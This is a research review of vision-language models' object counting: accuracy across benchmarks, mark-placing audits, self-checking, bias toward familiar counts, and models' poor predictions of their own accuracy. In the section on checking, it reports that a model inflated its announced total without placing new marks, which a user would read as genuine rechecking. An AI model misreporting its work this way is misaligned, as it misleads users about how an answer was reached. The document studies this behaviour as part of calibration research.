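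Of the 15 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, giving the exact number for 42.9 percent of the questions, followed by o4-mini at 34.4 percent. Gemini's accuracy was 60.3 percent for one to five objects, 44.0 percent for six to ten, 39.3 percent for 11 to 20 and 13.9 percent for more than 50. Accuracy therefore still declined as the number of objects grew, even with careful labels. The low score on the smallest sets suggests a different kind of failure, since a model that counts five dots perfectly can still miscount five objects in a scene.

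When Tamarapalli and colleagues accepted any answer within 10 percent of the correct count, Gemini's score rose to 58.3 percent. For fewer than ten objects, an answer within 10 percent has to be exact, so the whole gain comes from sets of ten or more. For those sets, the model's answers were often close but not exact.

Later benchmarks show that exact counting remains difficult outside simple dot pictures:

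- Rong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *UNICBench*, tested models on 5,300 images, including dense crowds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was exact on 20.3 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on 16.8 percent.
- *CountVideoBench* (2026) uses videos that each show one kind of stationary object. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exact on 27.6 percent and GPT-5.4 on 25.7 percent. LLaVA-Video-7B, a much smaller open model, reached 26.8 percent.
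- Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, measured average error on 500 images and did not report exact accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by 4.4 objects, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6.

These scores are a poor measure of progress over time, because the pictures differ so much between benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 percent on one benchmark and 20.3 percent on another. Models can also rank differently by exact accuracy than by size of error. In Rong and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact count more often than GPT-5, but its average error was about twice as large for images with 11 to 100 objects (22.1 compared with 11.0).

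Averages can also hide rare, very large mistakes. Di and colleagues report the root mean square error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large ones extra weight. For GPT-5.4 it was 44.4, about five times the plain average error. A single answer off by 1,000 would be enough to produce a figure of that size over 500 images, and a warning would be most valuable for answers like that.

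In these tests, Tamarapalli and colleagues told models to return one integer and nothing else, and Rong and colleagues told theirs never to refuse and always to give their best estimate. These instructions make answers easy to score, but a model that follows them cannot express doubt, even if it has a signal that its count may be wrong.

### Making the count visible

A wrong total doesn't show whether a model skipped objects, counted some twice or guessed. To find out, Jia and colleagues let models draw on the image. A model could place numbered marks at coordinates it chose, enlarge part of the image, grey out objects it had counted, or add a grid. The program behind these tools only drew and cropped and did not detect objects, so each mark showed where the model itself had located something.

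After each round of marks, the program returned the marked image with questions about whether every mark was on a separate object, whether any object was still unmarked and whether two marks shared an object. The model could then add marks, use another tool or answer, with up to six tool calls in all.

Jia and colleagues knew the position of every object in the dot pictures and dense photographs, so they could audit the marks. A program paired each mark with at most one object so that the total distance between them was as small as possible. It rejected pairs more than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects apart, with a minimum allowance of 15 pixels. The result sorts the errors into three kinds:

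- An omission is an object without a mark.
- A duplicate is a second mark on an object that already has one.
- A phantom is a mark that is not close to any object.

One photograph showed 46 logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 32 when it had to give a number directly, but after three rounds of marking it reached the correct total of 46. The audit found that only 44 of its marks were on separate logs. Of the other two, one repeated a log that was already marked and one was not on a log at all. Two logs had no mark. These errors cancelled out, so checking only the total would not have revealed them.

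The same thing happened on a larger scale with Flash-Lite. For every 100 objects in the dense photographs, it left 38 unmarked, added 25 phantoms and placed 4 duplicates. Its total was therefore about 91 marks per 100 objects, which looks like a modest undercount. The audit exaggerates the problem somewhat because the annotators marked only the approximate centre of each object. If a model marks one end of a long object, the program may record both an omission and a phantom. Even so, duplicates were much rarer than omissions, and children learning to count make these two errors in a similar proportion.

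Marking improved accuracy for only some models. It raised Flash-Lite's R80 from 7 to 20 and Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on photographs of two to ten objects from 66 to 79 percent. But it cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dots from 48 to 18 percent, and it didn't reliably change any model's accuracy on the dense photographs.

Much of this depended on how precisely a model could point. Among marks that the program matched to an object, Gemini 3.7 Flash's were typically 0.16% of the image's width from the object's centre, and GPT-5 mini's were 4.04% away. On the dot pictures, where the standard dots have a radius of 14 pixels, those distances would be about 1 pixel and 31 pixels. A model that misses by 31 pixels gets little help from marking the dots.

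A model might also estimate a total first and then draw that many marks, without using them to count. Jia and colleagues give evidence against this for the models that point well. On the dense photographs, the number of marks matched the same model's direct answer only 10 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model.

However, models do not always get their answer from the marks. In another version of the test, models had to place one mark at a time and look at the result before placing the next. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early and left 68 percent of the dots unmarked, but still gave the right total for 85 percent of the pictures.

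### What happens when models check

A model can discover that its count is wrong by checking it. But Flash-Lite placed a second round of marks in only 17 percent of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 47 percent, even though the program prompted them about missing and doubled marks after every round.

Jia and colleagues then tested directly whether models notice an omission. After a model's first round, the program secretly removed one correct mark and returned the image with the usual questions. On dot pictures, Gemini 3.7 Flash always restored the missing mark or started again. Flash-Lite did so in 81 percent of runs, GPT-5 mini in 47 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B in 45 percent. On dense photographs, the rates fell to 70, 34, 22 and 15 percent, respectively.

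Models were worst at finding a missing mark in the pictures where they made the most counting errors. Qwen3-VL-8B almost always reported the number of marks visible in the image, even when an object lacked one, because it read its answer from the marks without checking them against the scene.

Asking a model to check may even lower its accuracy. When Jia and colleagues removed the checking questions from Flash-Lite's instructions and repeated the test on 143 images, its exact accuracy rose from 39.9 to 45.5 percent. The difference is only eight images and could be due to chance, and Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy hardly changed.

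With the checking questions, Flash-Lite placed a second round of marks in 27 percent of runs, down from 38 percent without them. It reported a total higher than its number of marks in 13 percent of runs, up from 6 percent. When it did this after the checking questions, it was right only 17 percent of the time. The question about unmarked objects seems to have prompted the model to raise its reported total instead of looking for the missing objects and marking them. A user who reads "I checked and found a few more" could not tell that the model had raised its total without marking any more objects.

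Other departures from the marks were more successful. Across all models, when the announced total differed from the number of marks, it was closer to the truth 83 percent of the time. One explanation is that models ignored the marks and estimated, which would usually improve the totals of models that point badly. Models may instead have some information about when their marks are poor, but the results for individual models favour the first, simpler explanation. When the two numbers differed, the announced total was closer 86 percent of the time for GPT-5 mini, but only 55 percent of the time, barely above chance, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose marks are much better.

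A user could also check a model by asking it to count again. Jia and colleagues ran a similar test, showing models a picture and its mirror image, which contain the same number of objects. When it answered directly, Flash-Lite gave the same number for both only 36 percent of the time, so asking again would often have revealed its uncertainty.

Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same count for the original and mirrored pictures in 60 percent of pairs, but was right on only 27 percent of the originals and 25 percent of the mirrored pictures. More than half of its matching answers must therefore have been wrong. Matching counts are weak evidence that either is right, although a mismatch is still a useful warning.

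### Brief looks and hidden reasoning

Subitizing experiments show people an image only briefly, but a model can use the image throughout its answer, and many models reason at length first. Comparing a model's R80 with the human subitizing range may therefore mean comparing a careful count with a glance.

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, avoided part of this problem by letting people look for as long as they needed. They showed people and models one to eight irregular shapes, either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or all different colours. As the number of shapes grew, people took longer and the models became less accurate, with a correlation of −0.97 between people's response times and the models' accuracy. Budny and colleagues argue that people handle larger sets by moving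 their attention from object to object, and that models lack an equivalent way of going through an image.

Their test of this idea was to give models more opportunity to work in steps. They compared ordinary models with ones trained to reason at length, and with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using tools to crop the image. These are the results for eight objects:

| Eight shapes | People | Models answering directly | Reasoning models | o3 with image tools |
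|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 97% | 59% | 79% | 100% |
| Separate, different colours | 94% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| Overlapping, one colour | 74% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Overlapping, different colours | 74% | 15% | 29% | 28% |

Reasoning helped most when a model could refer to each object in words, as "the blue one" or "the green one". It did not help with overlapping shapes of the same colour, which are hard to tell apart in words. Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that variety helped, perhaps because different colours reduce interference between objects. The colours may instead just make the objects easier to list. People in Budny and colleagues' experiment gained no significant advantage from the colours.

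The results also show that extra reasoning can change a model's counting limit greatly for one kind of picture but not at all for another. Overlap made counting harder for people too. Across all set sizes, their accuracy with single-colour shapes fell from 99 percent when the shapes were separate to 70 percent when they overlapped.

Hidden reasoning complicates the R80 figures in particular. Jia and colleagues asked for a single number, but several models first generated reasoning that the user does not see. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer. For pictures with 150 dots, its median was 3,146. Grok 4.20's median was 1,894. The two Qwen models used none, and Claude Sonnet 5 used some in only 10 percent of its answers.

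As a control, Jia and colleagues repeated the test with this reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. Flash-Lite's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its R80 fell from 7 to 4. GPT-5 mini lost 9.4 percentage points of accuracy, and its R80 fell from 7 to 2. The models that answered without hidden reasoning had R80s of 2, 4, 6 and 7, close to what people manage with a brief look. By the same standard, Jevons would have an R80 of at least 6 for his throws of beans.

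Claude Sonnet 5 may be an exception, with an R80 of 20 and little hidden reasoning, although its interval begins at 6. The control is inconclusive for the strongest models. The provider did not allow Jia and colleagues to turn off Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning, and at the lowest setting the model still used about 500 tokens per answer, as many as before. Its R80 of 120 at that setting therefore does not measure what it can do at a glance. Its reasoning grows with the number of dots, much as people slow down when they have to count, which suggests that it goes through large sets in some kind of sequence.

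However, longer reasoning does not always involve counting. When Jia and colleagues told Gemini 3.7 Flash to work step by step in its visible reply, its R80 fell from 150 to 80. They read the 30 replies it gave for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. Eight of those 24 totals were exact, and the average across all 24 was 7.2 dots too low.

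High confidence is justified when a model has tallied 100 dots row by row, but not when it has added up rough estimates. If the reasoning is hidden, users can't tell from the answer which method the model used, because both produce an exact number.

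## Errors on small counts: altered familiar things and hidden objects

Models also miscount sets that are well inside their counting range. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five models a picture of a puma with five legs, and every model answered four. A model can give that answer without counting, because it knows how many legs pumas usually have. Dots have no usual number, so a model has to use the picture to get them right.

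Beyond a certain set size, a model counts less accurately because there is more to count. Its accuracy also depends on what the objects are, whether they are all visible and which of them the question asks about. These factors can cause errors even on sets of three or four.

### Familiar things with an altered part

Vo and colleagues built 1,392 test images. For the animal images, o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept the 91 best pictures, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. They used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe. They drew the flags, boards and grids with code.

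The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and gave every count correctly. On the altered pictures, they mostly gave the number that would have been right before the change:

| Subject | Alteration | Exact answers | Expected number |
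|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, points or circles | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

Both percentages are shares of all answers. Of the wrong answers about animals, 96 percent were the familiar number. Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test, so the expected number in a grid comes from the surrounding cells.

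The paper's headline accuracy of 17 percent also includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which guessing would get right half the time. Without those questions, the average is 11 percent.

Some of these tasks involve large numbers, such as the 32 pieces on a full chessboard or the 19 lines each way on a Go board, so a model might miscount even if it had no expectation about the answer. The animals are better evidence that expectation causes the errors, because the right answer is only three or five legs. The legs are also countable, since Molmo-72B, a model trained to mark objects in an image, answered 90 percent of the animal questions correctly when it marked the legs.

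### Confidence based on set size

If a model lowered its confidence only for large sets, its confidence would stay high on these errors. The first section's hypothetical model got 98 of 100 small counts right with a stated confidence of 98 percent, and 20 of 100 large counts right with a stated confidence of 20 percent. Suppose the test also had 100 altered animals and the model counted two of them correctly. Three or five legs is a small count, so its stated confidence would be 98 percent for these as well. Its calibration error would rise from 0 to 32 points, and its area under the ROC curve would fall from 0.90 to 0.64.

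Vo and colleagues asked two models how confident they were after each answer, and both were far too confident. Across all the tasks, o4-mini averaged 85 percent confidence and 20 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 98 percent confidence and 16 percent accuracy. These averages don't show whether either model was a little less confident when it was wrong.

Asking again would not have exposed the problem either. Vo and colleagues ran the same two models five times, and the most common answer to a question made up 93 percent of the replies on average. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's counts of mirrored pictures, an answer based on expectation is stable because the expectation does not change between runs.

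Prompting the models to be careful barely helped. Asking the five models to double-check raised their average accuracy by 2.7 points, and telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised it by 1.9. Telling them to locate each leg and count one by one raised accuracy on animals from 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Vo and colleagues also put the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered no for only 12 percent of pairs, while random guessing would have been right for half.

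The models also put little extra effort into these pictures. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36 percent of the questions. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the image, and it did so on 30 percent of the questions. It was right on 52 percent of those, twice its overall rate in ChatGPT. Because the model chose when to use the tools, they may not explain the whole difference. Even with tools, it was right on only 8 percent of the animal questions.

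### An ability that expectation overrides

A model that can count legs but answers from memory has a different problem from one that loses track among 60 dots. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for the first problem by putting worked examples in the prompt. The examples were pictures of other animals, some normal and some altered, each paired with the correct leg count. They made clear that the task was to count the legs in the picture, without revealing the answer for the next picture.

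Sixteen examples raised accuracy on altered animals by 33 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and by 29 points for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. These models could therefore often count the legs but did not do so by default. However, the examples also lowered their accuracy on normal animals, by 7 and 6 points respectively. In Vo and colleagues' test, two examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals from 10 to 25 percent but o4-mini's only from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. o4-mini sometimes disputed the labels on the examples.

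Training can weaken the expectation too, but the benefit may be narrow. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models initially got none of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right. After training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they got between 22 and 35 percent right. Their gains on other altered subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### Results for 2026 models

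Newer models do better on Vo and colleagues' images. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60 percent accuracy for Gemini 3.5 Flash on counting and yes-or-no questions combined. The five earlier models averaged 17 percent on counting questions and 25 percent on yes-or-no questions. But Gemini 3.5 Flash reached only 22 percent on *SABRE*'s own 600 images, which also contradict prior knowledge, so part of the improvement may be specific to the older test.

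Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *CounterCount*, testing 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, and kept most of the counts small to avoid the problem with chessboards. The models chose from four possible answers to each question, without extended reasoning.

Average accuracy was 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the familiar number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but 47.5 percent on altered ones.

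Missing parts were harder to notice than added ones. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, models gave the familiar number for 64 to 67 percent of the pictures with something removed and 22 to 36 percent of those with something added. The models Vo and colleagues tested almost always overlooked an added leg, but those models were older and had no list of answers to choose from. The change was also always a single leg, whereas some of Alzahrani and colleagues' pictures had stranger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads.

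When pictures were altered so that the familiar number was wrong, accuracy still depended on the number of parts, falling from 69 percent for two parts to 20 percent for seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on normal pictures, because a model can use memorized facts, such as how many legs a spider has, instead of counting. A test that used only normal pictures of familiar objects could therefore miss the limit on how many parts a model can count.

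Alzahrani and colleagues also tried warning the models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8 percent. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Are people misled too?

People also see what they expect, especially when they look only briefly. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animal pictures, with viewing times from 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people were right on 50 percent of the altered animals and gave the familiar number for 34 percent. Accuracy rose to 70 percent at 0.5 seconds, 83 percent at 1 second and 94 percent at 2 seconds.

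Expectation also misleads people, but much less than it misled these models, and people mostly correct the error when given a little more time. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose from a list of answers and saw five altered animals among ten, so they could learn to expect them. The models had no such warning, but when Alzahrani and colleagues gave models an explicit one, it closed little of the gap.

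Their own human baseline is higher. The majority answer among 25 people, who looked for a few seconds, was right on 98.9 percent of normal pictures and 97.5 percent of altered ones. Using the majority answer hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98 percent of the time.

Vo and colleagues did not report how confident people were, so their study cannot show whether those who missed the fifth leg felt any doubt. They may have felt none, like the students in Yildirim and Sayim's study who confidently reported two lines when there were three.

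### Counting several kinds of shape

Expectation can't explain errors on plain triangles, circles and squares. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, drew these shapes in black outline on a white background, all the same size and never overlapping. Each image had one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model had to give a separate count for each kind. The score is the share of those counts that were exact:

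| Model | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |

The best of the eight models that Guo and colleagues tested gave the exact count on only 60 percent of images with one kind of shape, so their conclusion that models count reliably on such images is too generous. They also conclude that models fail when there are several kinds of shape.

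The second half has a confound, because pictures with three kinds of shape contain about 31 objects on average, compared with about 10 for one kind, so accuracy could fall just because the picture is more crowded. Crowding alone does not fit Gemini's results well, though. Its accuracy fell by only 4 points when the average number of objects doubled, then by 24 points when that number rose by another 50%. A cleaner test would keep the total fixed and compare, say, 12 triangles with four each of three shapes.

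In earlier experiments, variety among the objects could help models count, but the models only had to give one total. To keep separate counts, a model must also assign every object to the right kind, which is another possible source of error.

Guo and colleagues also told models to count the left half of the image, then the right, and add the two, which lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models. Telling them to count one kind of shape at a time appeared to lower accuracy for all eight, but the baseline was their scores on single-shape images, where that instruction would make no difference. Compared with its score on images with three kinds of shape, Gemini's accuracy hardly changed (30 and 29 percent).

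### Objects behind a box

Budny and colleagues tested overlapping shapes, while Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, hid some objects completely. They covered part of a regular pattern of objects, such as a grid or circle, with a black box and asked how many objects there would be if the pattern continued behind it. They used 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings. The drawings are more relevant to small counts because they have 5 to 15 dots or squares, usually with one to six hidden.

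Pothiraj and colleagues measured the size of the error in each answer:

error = 100 × |true number − answer| / (true number + answer)

On this measure, answering 10 when there are 12 objects is an error of 9 percent. The average error of four models from 2024 on the drawings was 9.3 percent without the box and 14.2 percent with it. GPT-4o did best, with errors of 5.9 and 9.7 percent respectively. Three students who tried 100 of the covered drawings had an error of 0.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for GPT-4o on the same drawings.

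The models' errors grew with the number of hidden objects and depended less on the total, so confidence based on the total would be a poor guide to accuracy here as well. GPT-4o's replies could also look carefully calculated. For one photograph of nuts, it multiplied six by six, added nine for the hidden section and answered 45, but there were 42.

Part of the difficulty was counting the visible objects. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave GPT-4o the coordinates of those objects as text, its error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Adding the coordinates of the hidden objects reduced the error to 2.9 percent.

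A regular pattern lets a viewer work out how many objects are hidden, but *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) points out that objects in natural scenes are often irregularly arranged. If a box covers part of a heap of coins, a viewer cannot tell from the picture how many are behind it, so a model should be unsure of the total even if only five coins are visible. *CAPTURe* was not designed to reward such uncertainty, and it assigned the maximum error of 100 percent to any reply that did not give a single number.

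## Asking models to predict their accuracy as objects multiply

Someone who needs to count the objects in a few hundred photographs could first ask a model what share of the photographs it would get right. If the model predicted lower accuracy for the more crowded photographs, the user could count those another way. Kim and Moon asked 27 open and six proprietary models for such predictions and compared them with the models' actual accuracy. This is the most direct test of whether models know in advance where their counting becomes unreliable.

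These advance predictions are about a whole class of questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's chance of solving even a single question from its confidence in one reply, because a model that generates replies with some randomness can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

### Photographs of up to 50 objects

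The photographs came from *CountQA*, for which Tamarapalli and colleagues photographed everyday scenes and counted the objects themselves. Kim and Moon sorted the photographs into six ranges by the true number of objects: 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, 11–15, 16–20 and 21–50. For each range, they showed a model three example questions with their photographs and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They repeated this with three sets of examples and three wordings and averaged the nine replies. They then measured the model's actual accuracy on another 100 questions in each range.

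They then compared how far each model predicted its accuracy would drop from the first range with how far it actually dropped. A model that predicts 90 percent accuracy for 1–3 objects and 85 percent for 21–50 has a predicted drop of 5 points. Comparing drops keeps a model's general overconfidence from affecting the result.

None of the 27 open models predicted that its accuracy would fall by 10 points or more between the smallest sets and the largest, and 22 of them kept their predictions within 5 points. All 27 underestimated how much their accuracy would fall.

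The same models readily lowered their predictions when the images got worse. Kim and Moon degraded images in five ways for four other kinds of question: reading text, finding small details in large images, recognizing attributes such as colour, and reading values from charts. The table compares the predictions for the first and last levels of each degradation. Two models did not follow the reply format often enough to be included in four of the rows.

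| Change | Open models | Predicted a fall of at least 10 points | Predicted a change within 5 points | Predicted too large a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More objects | 27 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 3 | 17 |
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 0 | 23 |
| Grey boxes over the image | 25 | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 1 | 13 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 |

Of 25 models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and 23 of those 24 predicted too large a drop. Some predictions were as low as zero, although guessing alone keeps accuracy above zero on multiple-choice questions.

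The flat predictions for counting therefore reflect more than a tendency to give the same number to every question of this form. Models may be judging image quality instead of task difficulty. A sharp photograph of 40 blueberries is hard to count but, unlike a blurred one, has no visible defect. The format may also have contributed, because each prompt showed examples from a single range without saying that they were crowded.

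The models' predictions hardly reflected even the general rule that larger sets are harder to count. For 23 of the 27 models, the average drop in accuracy among the other open models predicted the model's actual drop better than its own prediction did.

These results are for models with extended reasoning switched off. Kim and Moon repeated the tests with reasoning on for two models. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 32.3 to 9.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 36.9 to 29.3 for Gemma-4-31B. These averages cover both the count ranges and the lower resolutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was in counting.

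### The two exceptions

Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted its own drop in counting accuracy much better than the other models' average did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted its own drop about as well as that average did. Kim and Moon attribute both results to how well these two models count. The two models' accuracy fell far less than the open models' as the number of objects grew, so they had only a small drop to predict.

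Suppose a strong model's accuracy falls by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points over the five ranges after the first, while the other models' average falls by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If the strong model predicts no change, giving the same accuracy for all six ranges, it is off by 6 points on average and easily beats the other models' average, which is off by 24. A weaker model that also predicted no change, and whose accuracy fell as much as the average, would be off by 30.

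When a model's predicted and actual accuracy both stay nearly constant as objects are added, the match is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Most of the open models also predicted nearly constant accuracy, but their predictions were wrong because they counted less accurately.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions are a little better than this suggests, because they are not flat in every test. Under blur, compression, grey boxes and noise, its predicted drops were only 3 points further from the truth than the other models' average, compared with 15 points for the typical open model. A stronger test would use pictures with enough objects, perhaps several hundred, that its counting accuracy does collapse, and check whether its predicted accuracy falls at about the same number of objects.

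### Removing what is hard for every model

Even if a model's predicted accuracy drops at the right number of objects, the prediction may only reflect what is hard in general. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct self-report is evidence of introspection only if nobody could have worked it out from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which language models appeared to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models. By that standard, predicting lower accuracy for a cluttered photograph is not enough to show introspection, because anyone can see the clutter.

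Kim and Moon separate the two kinds of knowledge by comparing each model with the others. They did this for 11 kinds of visual task. One of these is counting, with 1,340 questions from three older benchmarks (BLINK, CV-Bench and TallyQA), so its scores are separate from those for the six *CountQA* ranges. They work through the method for GLM-4.6V-Flash, which they chose by a fixed rule as a typical open model. Five of its 11 rows are enough to show the idea:

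| Kind of task | Accuracy | Other models' accuracy | Residual | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Counting | 77% | 71% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 88% | 86% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual maths | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

GLM-4.6V-Flash is 6 points better at counting than the other open models. Part of this lead reflects its general strength, since it beats the average on most kinds of task. To remove that part, Kim and Moon fit a straight line through all 11 kinds:

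expected accuracy = a + b × other models' accuracy

The other models average 71 percent on this task, and the fitted line predicts about 74 percent for this model. Its actual accuracy was 77 percent, a residual of +3 points, so it is slightly better at counting than its general strength and the task's difficulty would suggest.

A second line relates the model's predictions to the same averages and gives about 86 percent for counting. The model predicted 87 percent, a residual of +1. This prediction was 10 points too high, but it correctly placed counting a little above the line. The model also predicted that it would be relatively weak at finding small details, but this was its greatest strength compared with other models.

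The final score is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A model scores zero if it predicts the same accuracy for everything, or if its predictions reflect only what is hard for every model. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored +0.33. With 11 data points, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to +0.8, so this score alone is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

Across the 26 open models that followed the reply format, the average score was +0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Only 14 of the 26 scored above zero. Kim and Moon also checked for beliefs that many models share, such as that reading text is easy, by scoring each model's predictions about itself as if they were about the other models. These swapped predictions averaged −0.01. Models' own predictions scored 0.13 higher, but the interval for that difference, −0.002 to +0.263, just includes zero.

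The result also depends on the example questions. The average score was between +0.02 and +0.05 with four other sets of examples, and −0.06 when one prompt described all the kinds of task at once. Part of the +0.12 came from three Mistral models that often predicted 0 percent, sometimes adding that they could not process images. Without them, the average was +0.06. The evidence is compatible with a small amount of self-knowledge or none.

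The models had individual strengths and weaknesses to predict. Kim and Moon attribute 44 percent of the variation in the open models' accuracy to task difficulty and 36 percent to differences in the models' overall accuracy. The other 20 percent depends on the combination of model and task. This part has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, while the limited number of questions alone would produce only about 1.6.

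Agreement between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a text model's internal activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activations mostly did as well, because the two models were usually right or wrong on the same questions. Among questions that only one model answered correctly, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics.

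Kim and Moon ran a similar check on three vision-language models, using activations from just before each model stated a prediction. Their classifiers detected no information in the activations about which kinds of task were particularly hard for that model. However, the classifiers had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from, so they could easily have missed a weak signal.

### Picking the harder of two tasks

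A user may only need to know which of two tasks a model would do worse. Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions identified the harder task in 52 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other models' average accuracy identified it in 94 percent.

The original examples produced the worst result here. With the four other sets, the predictions were right in 58 to 68 percent of cases, which is better than guessing but far below the other models' average. No more than two models matched that average with any one set.

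When asked directly which of two tasks they would do better at, the models chose correctly only 42 percent of the time. They picked the task listed first in two thirds of their replies, but this habit doesn't explain the low score. Kim and Moon asked about every pair in both orders, so the habit alone would produce a score of 50 percent. The models also seem to misjudge what they are good at. On average, they predicted accuracies 7 points higher on reasoning tasks, such as expert-level questions and visual maths, than on perceptual tasks, which include counting. Their actual accuracy was 10 points higher on the perceptual tasks.

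The models did somewhat better when asked about "a typical vision-language model" than about themselves. They picked the task that was harder for models in general in 60 percent of pairs, compared with 46 percent when they predicted their own accuracy. They also picked the task that was harder for them individually more often (59 percent compared with 52), so they have some information about difficulty that they do not use when predicting their own accuracy.

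A model can predict its overall accuracy well and still misjudge how it will do on particular tasks. The open models predicted 84 percent accuracy on average and reached 72 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated their accuracy by 12 and 18 points, respectively. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86 percent and reached 87 percent, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it was right 94 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions ranked the tasks better than the other models' average did. Its predictions put 85 percent of task pairs in the correct order, compared with 70 percent for that average. When asked directly to choose between the two tasks in a pair, it chose correctly for 49 percent of pairs.

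Text models are a little better at predicting their success on individual problems. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Much of that ability may be explained by some questions being harder for models in general. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting compared a model's own repeated yes-or-no predictions with the average prediction of all the models in their study. In six of the seven, the group average better predicted which questions the model would get right.

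### Learning from marked answers

Perhaps the models lacked information about their past performance. Kim and Moon added 2, 5 or 15 earlier questions of the same kind to the prompt, along with the model's answers and whether each was correct. With 15 marked answers, the average error of the predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. The same 15 answers without the marks reduced it only to 19.

The models gained little from reading the questions themselves. A single line with the number of correct answers worked as well as the full record. Simply repeating the percentage correct from the record would have been more accurate than the models' predictions, with an error of about 9 points. When the researchers showed a model another model's record and presented it as its own, its predictions moved towards that record by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

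This fits a finding by Cash and co-authors, which Liu and colleagues highlight in their survey, that chatbots, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. A model that cannot identify its past errors can learn little from its answers unless someone marks them, and a user with 15 marked counts can calculate the percentage correct without asking the model.

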